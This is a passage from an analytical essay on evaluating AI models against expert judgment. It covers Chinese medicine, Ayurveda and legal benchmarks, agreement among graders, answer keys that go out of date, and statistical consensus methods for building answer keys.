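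*TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested a much larger group of 101 licensed practitioners, who each answered about 150 of the benchmark's 38,279 licensing questions. On the 4,801 questions that three practitioners answered, their majority vote was right 64.9% of the time. Nine of the 29 models tested did better, and the best, Qwen2-7B, scored 86.7%. All 29 are small enough to run on a well-equipped personal computer, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

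These scores don't show that a small model knows more medicine than a practitioner, because the practitioners spent a median of only 23.5 seconds on each question and their licences did not depend on the result. They did worst on regulations (50.9%) and best on diagnosis and patterns (73.0%), as one might expect of people who see patients every day and look up the rules when they need them.

Qwen2-7B may also have memorised many of the answers. It scored 87.3% on the 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong, slightly above its average. Someone who works out each answer usually finds at least some of the same questions hard. Some of the questions came from a web archive of past exam papers, which developers may have used as training data. Huang and colleagues attribute the Qwen family's strong results to the amount of Chinese text in its training, and that text could easily include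 old examinations. The practitioners were right on about 400 questions that Qwen2-7B missed.

*BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) includes 14,963 questions in English and Hindi on Ayurveda, the classical medicine of India. The questions come from government and professional examinations, and experts validated them. GPT-4o scored 59.7% on the Ayurveda questions, compared with 76.5% on Indian law, and scored eight points lower in Hindi than in English. Qwen3 235B scored 58.2% on Ayurveda. Both models are now old, but the gap between subjects suggests that their training covered Indian law better than Ayurveda.

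The same team built AyurParam, a small Ayurveda model (Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues, 2025). It scored 40.0%, more than several larger open models. But the benchmark paper lists the same English, Hindi and overall scores for Param-1, the general model underlying AyurParam. One set of results is probably mislabeled, so it is unclear how much the Ayurveda training helped.

### Cases graded against a practitioner's judgment

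A patient's case requires judgment, unlike an examination question, which usually has one textbook answer. In one MTCMB task, models must identify every disease and pattern that applies in each of 100 written cases. The best model got half of them exactly right. Top scores on the benchmark's other diagnosis and prescription tasks were also mostly between 40 and 60, but those scores depend largely on how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. A sound diagnosis in different words can lose marks, so the drop from above 90% on examinations overstates how much worse the models are with patients.

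Kong and colleagues checked the automatic scores against grades from human experts on 20 questions per task. The correlation was 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.87 for formulas. However, they averaged the scores across all models for each question before comparing them, so the correlation shows that the automatic scores can identify questions that models answer badly, but not that they can identify the best model. In the results table, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also have identical scores on all 12 tasks when given no worked examples, which looks like a copying error.

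Having practitioners read the answers avoids the problem of wording. In an early example, *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models in Naturopathy Consultation* (Mondal, Komarraju and colleagues, 2024), three naturopathy doctors rated five chatbots on 20 simulated cases. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 60 real outpatient cases. Sixteen models each wrote a report on every case, and 60 licensed physicians each wrote reports on six cases. Five senior practitioners graded all the reports on nine dimensions, including the pattern, the herbs and the doses, without knowing who had written them.

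DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 0.67 points more than the physicians on a five-point scale. It beat their average in 58 of the 60 cases. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were close behind. Three models built for Chinese medicine came last. One of them, BianCang, diagnosed 42 of the 60 patients with *feiwei*, a wasting disease of the lungs. Another, HuatuoGPT-2, prescribed the same decoction in 32 cases.

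The top models' largest lead was in medical advice, where thoroughness helps. They tended to explain more than physicians do in their notes, and some mixed English into their Chinese, so the graders may have guessed which reports came from models. The models also prescribed more herbs and higher total doses than the physicians. They prescribed danshen more often, and some of their prescriptions included pangolin scales, which come from a protected animal. GPT-5 added an irregular heartbeat and a history of anticoagulant treatment to a kidney patient's case.

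A separate review of the prescriptions found these problems, because the rubric has no dimension for safety. A report that scored 1 for ingredients because of one dangerous herb and 5 on the other eight dimensions would average 4.6 out of 5. The rubric rewards agreement with the graders' expectations and actual practice, and the graders could see what the treating physician had prescribed. The scores therefore measure how closely the models match the way senior practitioners work, and not patient outcomes, since no patient took a model's prescription.

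The graders' reliability was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the dimension, where 1 would mean that differences between graders had no effect on the scores. But these figures are for the average of five graders. A standard formula estimates the reliability of one grader from *R*, the reliability of the average:

reliability of one grader = *R* / (5 − 4*R*)

For prescriptions, *R* was 0.87, which gives an estimate of 0.57 for a single grader. For prescriptions written by physicians, *R* was 0.67 and the estimate falls to 0.29. Scores from a single grader would therefore have been much less dependable. The panel might also be less reliable when comparing models of similar quality, because graders easily agree on the weakest models' obvious errors, such as diagnosing a thyroid patient with migraine.

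All these tests give the model a complete record, but a practitioner learns about a patient in stages. *TCM-DiagCommit* (Hou and Hu, 2026) turns 1,834 existing cases into a test that reveals the evidence step by step. At each stage the model can commit to one of 148 patterns, ask for more evidence, defer or abstain. Some of the wrong options are similar to the right pattern, which makes the task much harder than choosing from a random list. The benchmark's rules determine when a model should commit. Practitioners would be better placed to set these rules, because they know which patterns are safe to treat provisionally while waiting for more information.

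### When two practitioners examine the same patient

A case has a clear correct answer only if competent practitioners tend to agree on it. *Experimental Studies of Inter-Rater Agreement in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Jacobson, Conboy and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and found low to moderate agreement, with a few exceptions. Most of the studies had significant flaws in methods and reporting.

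In *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes*, two practitioners used a structured form to diagnose the same 27 people. They agreed on the main pattern for 70% of them (kappa = 0.56). Nearly everyone also received at least one accompanying pattern, and the practitioners agreed on the complete diagnosis for only 41%.

Agreement was much lower in *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription*. Six practitioners, five of whom taught postgraduates, diagnosed simulated patients from a list of 73 organ patterns. Their agreement was only slight, which usually means a kappa of 0.20 or less, and most of them identified the correct pattern no more often than chance. They did better when they only had to name the affected organs. They also hardly agreed on acupuncture points, which makes the disagreement more serious than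 if their different patterns had led to the same treatment, as sometimes happens.

Practitioners agree more about what they see than about which pattern it indicates. In *Analysis of Agreement on Traditional Chinese Medical Diagnostics for Many Practitioners* (Lo, Cheng and colleagues, 2011), ten physicians examined the tongues of 15 patients, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. In *Interobserver Reliability of Tongue Diagnosis Using Traditional Korean Medicine for Stroke Patients*, kappa was 0.69 for a yellow coating and 0.51 for a red tongue, but only 0.29 for a moist coating. Much of the disagreement about patterns probably arises when practitioners decide which signs matter most.

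The results for Ayurveda are mixed. In *Reliability of Ayurvedic Diagnosis for Knee Osteoarthritis Patients*, four physicians examined 30 patients to determine each one's *prakriti*, or inborn constitution, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.02). *Interrater Reliability of Diagnostic Methods in Traditional Indian Ayurvedic Medicine* (Kurande, Bilgrau and colleagues, 2013) reports fair to moderate agreement on constitution among 15 doctors who examined 20 healthy people, but at best slight agreement on the pulse. This second study used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and may account for some of its higher agreement on constitution.

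### How high a model can score

If the answer key records one practitioner's diagnosis, low agreement among practitioners limits the score a model can meaningfully reach. Suppose that 60% of practitioners would diagnose a patient with pattern A, 25% with pattern B and 15% with pattern C. Two practitioners chosen at random would agree with probability 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. Without information about whose diagnosis is in the key, a model does best by answering A, which will match the key 60% of the time.

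The ceiling lies between the practitioners' rate of agreement and the square root of that rate. If the two practitioners in the prediabetes study were typical, the ceiling would be between 70% and 84% for the main pattern and between 41% and 64% for the complete diagnosis. These figures are rough because they come from only 27 people, but the best model's score of 50% on MTCMB's hardest diagnosis task may be near the ceiling rather than a poor result. Asking other practitioners to diagnose the same 100 cases would show whether it is.

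A model that scores well above the ceiling has probably learned the habits of whoever wrote the answer key, or has seen the answers, so developers should not treat the score as progress in diagnosis. Scores also depend on which practitioner writes the key. When *Visual Agreement Analyses* compared 11 practitioners' diagnoses of 15 patients, six practitioners consistently grouped together and one was an outlier by every measure. If the outlier wrote the key, a model would lose marks for agreeing with the majority.

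Examination questions largely avoid this ceiling because a board has fixed the answers. To do so, the board leaves out much of the uncertainty that a practitioner faces, so a score of 94% is weak evidence of how often a model's diagnosis would match a good practitioner's.

### Healers without a licence

The practitioners in TCM-Ladder, TCMQA and the outpatient study held licences, and the Ayurveda questions came from examinations. Relying on licences and examinations suits traditions with colleges and textbooks, but it leaves out a village bonesetter who learned from an uncle, or a midwife who knows her plants by their local names. Some written knowledge is also left out. Gorugantu and colleagues excluded unpublished manuscripts and private clinical notes from AyurParam's training data to protect privacy, which is a good reason, but it means the model learns only the published tradition.

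A licensed healer may have learned through apprenticeship rather than from books. Since 2017, for example, Chinese law has let people who trained with a master qualify through a practical assessment. Where no such route exists, evaluators have to find such healers another way, such as by asking patients and other healers whom they trust. In Samiksha, Indian community members helped shape tests of health chatbots. This shows that people without medical qualifications can contribute to an evaluation, although Samiksha was not about healers' own remedies.

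A bonesetter could listen to a chatbot's spoken advice about a sprained wrist and say what is wrong with it. Checking the bonesetter's judgment would be harder, because there is no textbook to consult and healers in neighbouring valleys may use the same name for different plants, one of them poisonous. A botanist would need to identify each plant, and a doctor would need to know when the wrist might be broken. As with other indigenous knowledge, the healer would also need a say over who keeps the recordings of their comments.

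### Should a test reward fidelity?

Many doctors would object to giving a model full marks for an orthodox remedy that nobody has shown to work. Developers train models to score higher on benchmarks, so such a benchmark could lead to chatbots that recommend useless treatments more convincingly. Some orthodox remedies are also dangerous. Chinese herbalists used *guan mu tong*, the stem of a birthwort vine, until doctors linked it to kidney failure and cancer, and China withdrew it in the early 2000s. A test based only on older books would have rewarded a model for prescribing it.

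The usual reply is that a model can describe a practice without endorsing it, just as a historian can explain bloodletting without recommending it. A model can likewise state a Hanafi ruling without claiming that it reflects God's will. Accurate description also protects patients, many of whom take herbs regardless of what their doctors think. A chatbot can warn a patient on warfarin about formulas that contain danshen only if it can identify them.

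This reply works well for an examination question about which formula the textbooks give for a pattern. It is much weaker for a test that asks for herbs, doses and instructions for a particular patient, because the answer is a prescription that a user may well follow. Gorugantu and colleagues built AyurParam on much the same distinction, requiring its training answers to come from a supplied passage and filtering out prescriptive treatment advice.

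Clinical evidence can help rule out harmful prescriptions, but it cannot simply replace the practitioners' judgment, because good trials cover only some of the formulas in use and a prescription adjusted to one person is difficult to test. A pharmacist could fail any prescription likely to harm the patient, and practitioners could then grade the rest for fidelity. The 100 safety questions in MTCMB, which cover subjects such as toxic herbs, pregnancy and acupuncture, are a starting point for this screening. The best model averaged 88% on them, but Kong and colleagues found that every model frequently missed rare contraindications, which patients are least likely to know about.

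## Legal scholars and practising lawyers

Law is better suited to benchmarks than Chinese medicine is. Two lawyers who disagree about a filing deadline can usually look it up, whereas two practitioners of Chinese medicine who diagnose the same patient differently have few agreed ways to find out who is right. Law schools and bar examiners also already employ trained graders, and lawyers are used to marking an argument separately from its conclusion. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, so the result of a case is a poor measure of the lawyer's work.

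*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) grades AI models on how well they show their reasoning in the four steps taught in German law schools. Suppose a boy kicks a football through a neighbour's window. A student first names the rule that might apply, which is that anyone who negligently damages another person's property must pay for it. The student then defines negligence as a failure to take reasonable care, applies the definition to a boy shooting hard at a wall beside a window, and finally states the result. An answer that said only "He must pay" would be correct but would earn very few points. In *BenGER*, the criteria linked to these steps carry 90 of the 100 points.

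Trained graders still disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on the German scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average. That is the gap between the most generous grader and the harshest, so it exaggerates the usual disagreement. If the marks were roughly normally distributed, two graders chosen at random would differ by about 2 points. Since the pass mark is 4, that difference is still enough to decide whether some students pass.

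Some disagreements come from gaps in the marking rules. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar examination answer that reached the right result without citing the decisive section of the statute. Three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Under the rules, a correct result gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but the rules don't cover a missing citation. The examiners could not have resolved this disagreement by reading more carefully, because someone first has to decide how much a missing citation should affect the mark.

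### From LegalBench to whole legal tasks

*LegalBench*, the first large benchmark by legal professionals, started from the premise that lawyers are best placed to choose the tasks. The 2022 paper presented a prototype and invited contributions. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) published the full version, which has 162 tasks. Its 40 authors include professors at Stanford, Georgetown and other law schools, and staff of the legal technology company Casetext. Most of the tasks are short questions about US law with fixed answers.

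Models now do so well on LegalBench that the benchmark can hardly separate the best ones. According to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led in October with 88.6%, and the next nine models were within 1.6 points of it. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. One question asks where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The key gives Rule 4, which covers notifying a defendant of a lawsuit. An answer that gave Rule 5, which covers serving later documents, and mentioned Rule 4 for summonses earned no credit. Vals AI acknowledges that both rules concern notice and that the question only implies which kind of notice is meant.

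Newer benchmarks have models write the longer texts that law students and lawyers produce. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses university examinations, and *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from professionals' own work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test by Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. The test gives a model a folder of documents and a brief instruction, much as a partner would give work to a junior lawyer. Scale AI, which developed PRBench, publishes current scores for PRBench's legal questions, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) provides them for Harvey's benchmark.

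| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Size | Best score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Legal professionals, many of them academics | 162 tasks | 88.6% (Claude Fable 5) | Vals AI |
| LEXam, open questions | Law professors in Zurich | 2,841 questions | 70 out of 100 (GPT-5) | Fan and colleagues |
| PRBench, legal part | Lawyers' own work | 500 tasks, 9,092 criteria | 61 out of 100 (Muse Spark 1.3) | Scale AI |
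| BenGER, published cases | A German journal for law students | 581 cases | 62 out of 100 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Nagl and colleagues |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Work for clients of law firms | 1,250 tasks, about 75,000 criteria | 27% of tasks (Gemini 4 Argon) | Vals AI |

China has similar projects. *LexRubric* (2026) covers 649 tasks from legal advice and judicial examinations, with 12,337 criteria written by experts. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several universities, applies rubrics to legal practice.

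### University examinations in Zurich

LEXam draws on 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set between 2016 and 2023, in German and English. The professors wrote model answers to the open questions. LEXam also has 4,696 multiple-choice questions, but Fan and colleagues generated these by recombining statements from 761 original questions, so they are less varied than 4,696 separately written questions would be.

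The multiple-choice format is also much harder than it looks. In one set, each question has five statements, and the model must choose the option that lists the true ones. The 32 options cover every possible combination, so the model has to judge all five statements correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 36% of the questions. If it was equally likely to be right about each statement, it judged about 81% of them correctly, since 0.81⁵ is about 0.35. The two best models in the main multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each scored about 52.5% with 16 options.

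On the open questions, GPT-5 scored 70 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 10. These models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. The models did worse on Swiss law than on international law, and worse on German exams than on English ones. The German and English exams contain different questions, so the results cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the law.

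To measure agreement, Fan and colleagues had three legal experts grade 50 answers from 0 to 10. Any two experts' marks differed by about 2 points on average. The marks had an average correlation of 0.70 and a weighted kappa of 0.49. Kappa may be lower partly because some experts graded more harshly than others. If one grader always gives two points less than another, their marks correlate perfectly but their kappa is lower. The experts may therefore agree more about how to rank the answers than about what marks to give them.

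Three AI models graded the full set, and each answer received the lowest of their three scores. Fan and colleagues adjusted the grading instructions to reward answers that follow the structure of the professor's reference answer and to penalise made-up citations. This works well where the law is settled, but where courts have not decided a point, a well-argued answer that disagrees with the professor could lose marks. Nagl and colleagues take more account of such disagreement in BenGER. They collected three independent reviews of each of 45 solutions and treat the marks as a range of plausible expert opinions.

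### Lawyers' own questions and weights

For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals in law and finance. Everyone who worked on the legal part has a law degree. They wrote questions that they or their clients would actually ask, and about half of the legal questions are written from a non-lawyer's point of view. For each question, the expert who wrote it also wrote between 10 and 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A second expert reviewed the work. As in the rubric for the fasting question, an answer's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, as a share of the maximum. A model judges whether an answer meets each criterion.

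Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria across both fields as accurate and relevant. The typical legal question has 17 criteria, so an expert might reject about one criterion per question. When two experts graded the same answers to 101 tasks, their agreement on whether the answers met each criterion had a kappa of 0.59.

In PRBench's current ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, scores 43 on the legal questions, while the much older GPT-5 Pro scores 50. The newer model seems unlikely to know less law. PRBench grades answers against a long list of criteria, which rewards covering many points, so a model that replies more briefly could lose marks even if its advice is sound. Comparing the two models' answers at similar lengths would show how much length affects their scores.

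Meta's Muse models hold five of the top eight places on PRBench, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. The PRBench questions are also public, so any developer could have trained on them. But Muse models came second and third on the held-out part of Harvey's benchmark, which suggests that their PRBench lead is not due only to preparation for that test.

### Two lawyers grade one answer

In one PRBench question, a lawyer asks for the best defence before trial for a client in New Hampshire. A police officer searched the client's house without a warrant, and the client used his phone to film the officer without telling him. The officer arrested the client in the driveway, and prosecutors charged the client with felony wiretapping because the video has sound.

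The table shortens five criteria from the real rubric. Lawyer A keeps the original weights, while the invented Lawyer B changes some. Both grade an imaginary answer that cites *Glik*, discusses the driveway, suggests talking to the prosecutor and warns that the law is less certain inside the house. The answer omits the client's state of mind.

| Criterion | Lawyer A | Lawyer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal ruling on filming police in public | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
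| Argues that the indictment fails if it does not allege a knowing state of mind | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| Argues that the officer could not expect to go unrecorded in the driveway | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Argues the same about the inside of the house | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8, for the warning |
| Suggests taking these arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| **Total** | **21 of 38 (55%)** | **35 of 38 (92%)** |

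The lawyers disagree about whether the officer had a right to privacy in the house. Lawyer A thinks the officer plainly had none. Lawyer B thinks a court might treat a conversation in a private home differently, and so credits the warning instead. This disagreement accounts for 8 of the 14 points between them.

The other 6 points come from weighting. Lawyer B agrees that the state-of-mind argument is correct but expects the prosecutor to respond with a new indictment, and thinks an early conversation is more likely to end the case. If Lawyer B used Lawyer A's weights, the total would fall from 92% to 76%, and the remaining 21-point gap would come from their disagreement about the law.

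Disagreements about the law and disagreements about scoring need different remedies. The lawyers can research the law on recording inside a house, and a court may settle it. But courts won't decide how many points a conversation with the prosecutor is worth, which may depend on whether the client cares more about avoiding a trial or establishing a right to film the police. When a benchmark publishes only total scores, readers can't tell which kind of disagreement the lawyers had. If several lawyers vote on each criterion, their majority views can together imply a result that most of them reject, which legal theorists call the doctrinal paradox.

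The real rubric also has a disputable penalty of at least 8 points for mentioning defences such as suppressing evidence or the right to a speedy trial. Its author presumably thought these defences distracted from the constitutional argument, but many defence lawyers would at least consider suppression after a search without a warrant.

The question also concerns the law of one state, New Hampshire, which generally requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording. New York requires only one participant's consent, so an answer about New Hampshire could be wrong if the client moved the conversation to New York. For this reason, PRBench encouraged experts to indicate the jurisdiction in their questions.

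### Comparing answers and passing every criterion

Asking lawyers to compare answers might work better than asking them to score answers with a rubric, if they agree more about which answer is better than about what score it should get. Yang and colleagues tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers then scored answers with a rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others.

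When the lawyers compared answers, they preferred the one from the higher level 67% of the time. Rubric scores put it ahead only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

This result probably makes rubrics look worse than they are. Claude's instructions varied qualities such as depth and nuance, while the rubrics mainly checked for specific content. Answers from different levels tied in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. The better answers were also usually longer. In a follow-up that reversed the lengths, Yang and colleagues estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answers. Longer legal work may be more thorough, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on legal grading, reports that marks also rise with legal jargon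 and neat handwriting.

Lawyers comparing answers agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66% of the time, so comparison doesn't remove disagreement. Developers also can't tell from a comparison what to fix. More structured rubrics may help with both problems. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers agreed closely when the rubric divided a case into a tree of legal issues. SoK cautions that graders still differ in how harshly they score and can read the same criterion differently.

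Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has a much stricter rule, passing a task only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report on a company purchase that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since a missed risk could change the deal. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. With about 60 criteria per task, a model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each one independently would pass only about 10% of tasks. The criteria Gemini missed must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, which is useful for a firm to know when deciding what to delegate.

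This rule also means that a single criterion no answer can meet makes the whole task impossible to pass. Harvey found and removed 17 such criteria from the 120 held-out tasks. If each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass before the removal. Under ordinary scoring, one such criterion out of 60 would lower a task's score by less than 2 points.

### Answer keys that expire

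A correct answer key can become wrong when the law changes. IslamicLegalBench mostly avoids this problem because its answers describe what historical texts contain, but LEXam's professors wrote their exams under Swiss laws that have since changed. Until the end of 2022, for example, a child in Switzerland could claim at least three quarters of their statutory share of a parent's estate, whatever the will said. Since January 2023, the minimum has been half of that share. If a 2018 exam asked about this without giving a date, a model that answered "half" today would lose marks even though its answer is correct under current law.

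The old answer is still right for some families. If the parent died in 2022, the child can claim three quarters even if the case reaches court in 2026. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law in force when the relevant events happened generally governs a dispute, although a newer law sometimes applies to earlier events, for example to better protect someone's rights. A model therefore has to identify the event that matters and find the version of the law that applies to it.

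Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, use 312 expert-checked questions on German statutes to test whether models apply the version of a law that governs the events in question. They study two opposite errors, applying a rule that lawmakers have replaced and applying a new rule to events that an older one governs. A model that always uses the latest law would avoid the first error but make the second.

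Most benchmarks cannot detect either error reliably. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), on Korean law, notes that most benchmarks assume a fixed governing rule. *NitiBench+* (2026), on Thai law, examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44, the answers cite statutes, but only 9 record which version an answer relies on, and only 10 state the date of the law they test. The team also checked its own earlier benchmark, built on the statutes as they stood in 2024, and found that lawmakers had already amended more than a quarter of the sections it cites. Those sections may well change again.

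The simplest way to keep a benchmark answer from going out of date is to put a date in the question. "What could a child claim if a parent died in Zurich in 2018?" will have the same answer in 2040. But people mostly ask about current law, so a benchmark also needs undated questions, and someone has to check their answers whenever lawmakers amend a statute. LEXam records the year of each exam, which would help a Swiss lawyer find the questions to recheck. Court rulings can also change how a statute applies without changing its text, so software that only tracks amendments would miss some outdated answers.

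### Lawyers who are missing

Most of these tests come from law faculties, AI companies and lawyers who serve businesses. All the tasks in Yang and colleagues' study represent work for large commercial firms. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* names four of the eight firms that supplied questions for a 2025 comparison of legal AI tools. Two of the four, Fisher Phillips and Ogletree Deakins, represent employers in disputes with workers. A lawyer who represents workers might have asked different questions about the same laws.

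Legal aid lawyers, who advise people unable to pay, might also weigh parts of the same answer differently. For a tenant with an eviction notice, the most important sentence may be the deadline for replying. Guha, Zhang and colleagues say in *There is no free benchmark* (July 2026) that a chatbot for such tenants should also be clear and have an appropriate tone. They point out that lawyers have no universally accepted measure of a good contract, so the choice of graders can affect both the standard and the marks.

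The time required helps explain who takes part. Yang and colleagues' lawyers spent 242 hours grading 30 tasks, about six weeks of full-time work for one person. Large firms could donate some of that time, but a legal aid office with a waiting list would have to turn clients away. A fund that paid such offices for their lawyers' time would make it much easier for them to contribute.

Small jurisdictions get little attention even in international benchmarks. PRBench's 1,100 tasks in law and finance, all in English, cover 114 countries and dependencies. That is an average of fewer than ten each, too few to show a lawyer in Malawi or Fiji whether a model knows local law. A national bar association could adapt its own past examinations into a benchmark, as Fan and colleagues did with Zurich's, if it had the right to publish them and experts to keep the answers current.

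Customary law is harder to add to a benchmark because its rules may not be in a statute or textbook. South African courts must apply customary law where it is relevant, and they distinguish the version in old codes and judgments from the living law that communities follow. A law professor who used the old codes to write an answer key on inheritance could mark a model wrong for describing what families do now. Elders and community courts would know the current practice, though they might disagree with one another or object to publishing it. A benchmark for customary law therefore needs them to have authority over the answers, and it needs a lawyer who knows when a court will apply the rules.

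## Combining many judgments into one answer key

Five elders may give a researcher three different answers about who inherits a house, but an answer key normally allows only one. Researchers usually choose it by majority vote, which takes little effort and is easy to explain. But the majority can often be wrong. The majority vote of the practitioners of Chinese medicine, for example, missed more than a third of the licensing questions.

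The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when to trust a majority. Suppose each grader answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly and graders make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%. But if each grader is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%, so adding graders makes the answer key worse.

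These figures assume that every question has one correct answer for all graders, that each grader is right more often than not, and that graders make their mistakes independently. These assumptions can easily fail in a community evaluation. For example, three imams who studied under the same teacher may all be repeating one opinion, in which case their unanimous vote is worth little more than one vote. A simple majority vote also counts a beginner's answer as much as an expert's, because whoever counts the votes doesn't know which is which.

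### Finding the experts without an answer key

Anthropologists faced this problem long before anyone tested chatbots. A researcher who asks villagers about plants often knows neither the right answers nor which villagers know the most. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from how much the villagers agreed with one another. Two tennis players will agree about the rules of tennis more often than two people who have never played, because the players know the answers and the others are guessing. So the people who agree most with everyone else probably know the most, which is the idea behind a consensus model.

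In the model, each grader has a competence, *D*, which is the probability that the grader knows the answer to a question. A grader who doesn't know the answer guesses. On a yes/no question half the guesses are right, so a grader with a competence of 0.8 gives the right answer 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 90% of the time.

If two graders both know the answer, they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. For graders 1 and 2, therefore:

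agreement = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) / 2

which rearranges to:

2 × agreement − 1 = *D*₁ × *D*₂

One pair of graders can't settle both competences, because many pairs of numbers have the same product. With three graders there are three pairs and three unknowns:

| Pair | Agreement | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.65 | 0.30 |

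Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third cancels B and C and leaves A's competence squared: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. A's competence is therefore 0.8, B's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and C's is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. Without using an answer key, we can work out that A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, including lucky guesses.

### Settling a split vote

Each grader's competence determines how much their vote should count. A is right nine times for every mistake, B four times and C three times. If yes and no were equally likely before the vote, the odds in favour of an answer are the product of these numbers for the graders who chose it, divided by the product for those who didn't.

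| Vote | Odds for the majority's answer | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 108 to 1 | 99% |
| A and B against C | 36 to 3 | 92% |
| A and C against B | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| B and C against A | 12 to 9 | 57% |

Romney and colleagues write the same rule as a sum, in which each vote has the weight ln[(1 + *D*) / (1 − *D*)]. A's weight is 2.20, B's 1.39 and C's 1.10. B and C together have 2.49, so they narrowly outvote A.

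In this example the weighted vote always picks the same answer as a plain majority, but it also shows which answers are uncertain. A researcher could accept the first three kinds of result and send the fourth, where the majority is barely more likely to be right than wrong, to a senior scholar. If A's competence were slightly higher, at 0.9, A would be right 19 times for every mistake. The answer would then change, because A's vote would outweigh B's and C's combined by 19 to 12.

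Agreement rates are also estimates, and the correction for guessing doubles their error. If B and C agree on 65% of 40 questions, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the product of their competences could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. With 1,000 questions, it would be between about 0.24 and 0.36. Adding graders also helps, because each grader then appears in more pairs.

### How well the model recovers a known key

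Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they already knew. They gave 41 students in a university's student union 40 true/false questions of general knowledge and estimated each student's competence only from how much the students' answers agreed with one another's. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' real scores. In two multiple-choice university exams, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

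The 41 students' weighted votes gave the right answer to every question but one. Most of them believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus in the film, when it was Kirk Douglas. The model counted the outvoted students' correct answer as a mistake. An answer key for a religious or medical tradition could contain the same kind of error, and no calculation from the votes alone would reveal it. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that consensus models assume the consensus is correct and need many questions before they can rate anybody. Its own method also asks people to predict how others will answer. Someone who says "not Burton, but most people will say Burton" may well know something that the majority doesn't.

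The model needs few people if they are knowledgeable. With four students, two strong and two weak, it got 37 of the 40 answers right. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 can settle at least 95% of yes/no questions with 99% confidence. At an average of 0.5, it takes 23. This is encouraging for small communities with few recognised experts, but the calculation holds only if those experts share one set of answers.

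### Different kinds of mistake

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) solved a closely related problem in medicine, where different observers record the same facts about a patient, some make errors, and nobody has the true answer to check against. Researchers who label data for machine learning now widely use the Dawid–Skene model.

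The model starts from a provisional answer to each question, which can be the majority's. It then estimates each observer's error rates as if the provisional answers were true, and uses those rates to work out how likely each possible answer is. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this procedure slow but sure.

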